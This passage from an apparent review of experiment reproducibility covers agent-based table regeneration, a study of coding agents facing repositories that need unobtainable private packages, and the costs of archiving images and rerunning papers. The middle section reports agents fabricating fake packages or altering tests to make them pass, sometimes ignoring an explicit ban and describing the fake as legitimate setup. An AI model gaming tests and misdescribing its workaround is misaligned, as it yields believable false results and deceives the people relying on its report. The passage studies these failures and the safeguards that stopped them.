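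Machine learning artifacts are likely to be harder to rerun than software engineering ones. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) tests whether agents can regenerate the tables in software engineering papers. It accepts only artifacts that come in a container and give the same output every time, and it excludes any that need a GPU or a company's private service. These limits keep the test fair and reduce the computing it needs, but they rule out most deep learning experiments.

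### Agents that invent a missing package

An agent can also make a program run by changing what the program does. In November 2026 Matter published a study of repositories that nobody could set up properly, because each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests.

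SetupX running Qwen3.5 Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs when the prompt had no rule against it. Matter then added a prompt rule that banned replacements and told the agent to report the problem instead, but the agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. In some cases it mentioned the rule, then described its fake as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

A ban worked much better when the agent also had a definite way to stop. Matter tested this with a simpler agent and two models, and both cheated in all 16 of their runs without any safeguards. Neither cheated in 16 runs when the prompt named the forbidden behaviour and a special command let the agent report the problem and end the run. The ban alone was enough for GPT-5.6 Luna. With only the ban, Qwen3.5 Plus cheated in just three runs, but in the other 13 it kept trying until the 60-step limit.

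The same safeguards cut fabrication in SetupX from 15 of 16 runs to none, once the agent could report a problem through a proper tool call. In Repo2Run they worked only after Matter also replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing the tests. The agents set up an ordinary repository successfully in every graded run, so the safeguards did not make them give up too easily. The evidence comes from two impossible repositories and two models, and other agents may behave differently.

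For someone repeating an experiment, a fake package is worse than a crash because the program may finish and print a believable number. The original team's lockfile would not supply a private package, but the package hash recorded in it would let a checker tell the real package from a fake.

### What disappears, and who pays

Records are useful only as long as someone keeps them. Kaggle runs notebooks in standard container images, so an old notebook should be easy to rerun if its image is still available. Jin and colleagues found that images more than two years old could no longer be downloaded. A digest identifies an image but doesn't contain it, so having the digest doesn't help once the image is gone.

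The loss of Papers with Code is a larger example. The site had joined Facebook with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". López-Moreno and colleagues report that tables of past benchmark results and many links between papers and code cannot be fully recovered, partly because volunteers had contributed them and the papers' authors had no copies. Hugging Face offered a successor, but it accepts results only for models on the Hugging Face site. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that a large company's backing does not make an archive permanent, and that an archive's survival depends on how it is funded and governed.

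Hardware also goes out of use. An archived image would have solved the package conflicts in the invented paper, but the image's old version of PyTorch would still have had no code for the student's newer GPU. The student would have needed to know the original GPU model and find one to rent, which gets harder every year. If an experiment used a model on a company's servers and the company has withdrawn it, an image or lockfile can't restore access to it, but saved prompts and answers still let others recalculate the score and examine the mistakes.

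Storage is the smaller expense. A lockfile takes up a few kilobytes, and a deep learning image often takes up several gigabytes. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. At 10 gigabytes each, images for 5,000 papers would take up 50 terabytes, which a large university could store.

Computing time costs much more. Salunkhe and colleagues price an hour on an H100 GPU at $2 and allow at most 96 hours per paper, or $192. At that maximum, one attempt at each of 5,000 papers would cost $960,000. This would cover one result per paper, using the cheapest version of the experiment that still supports the main claim, and would exclude papers that need more than 96 hours.
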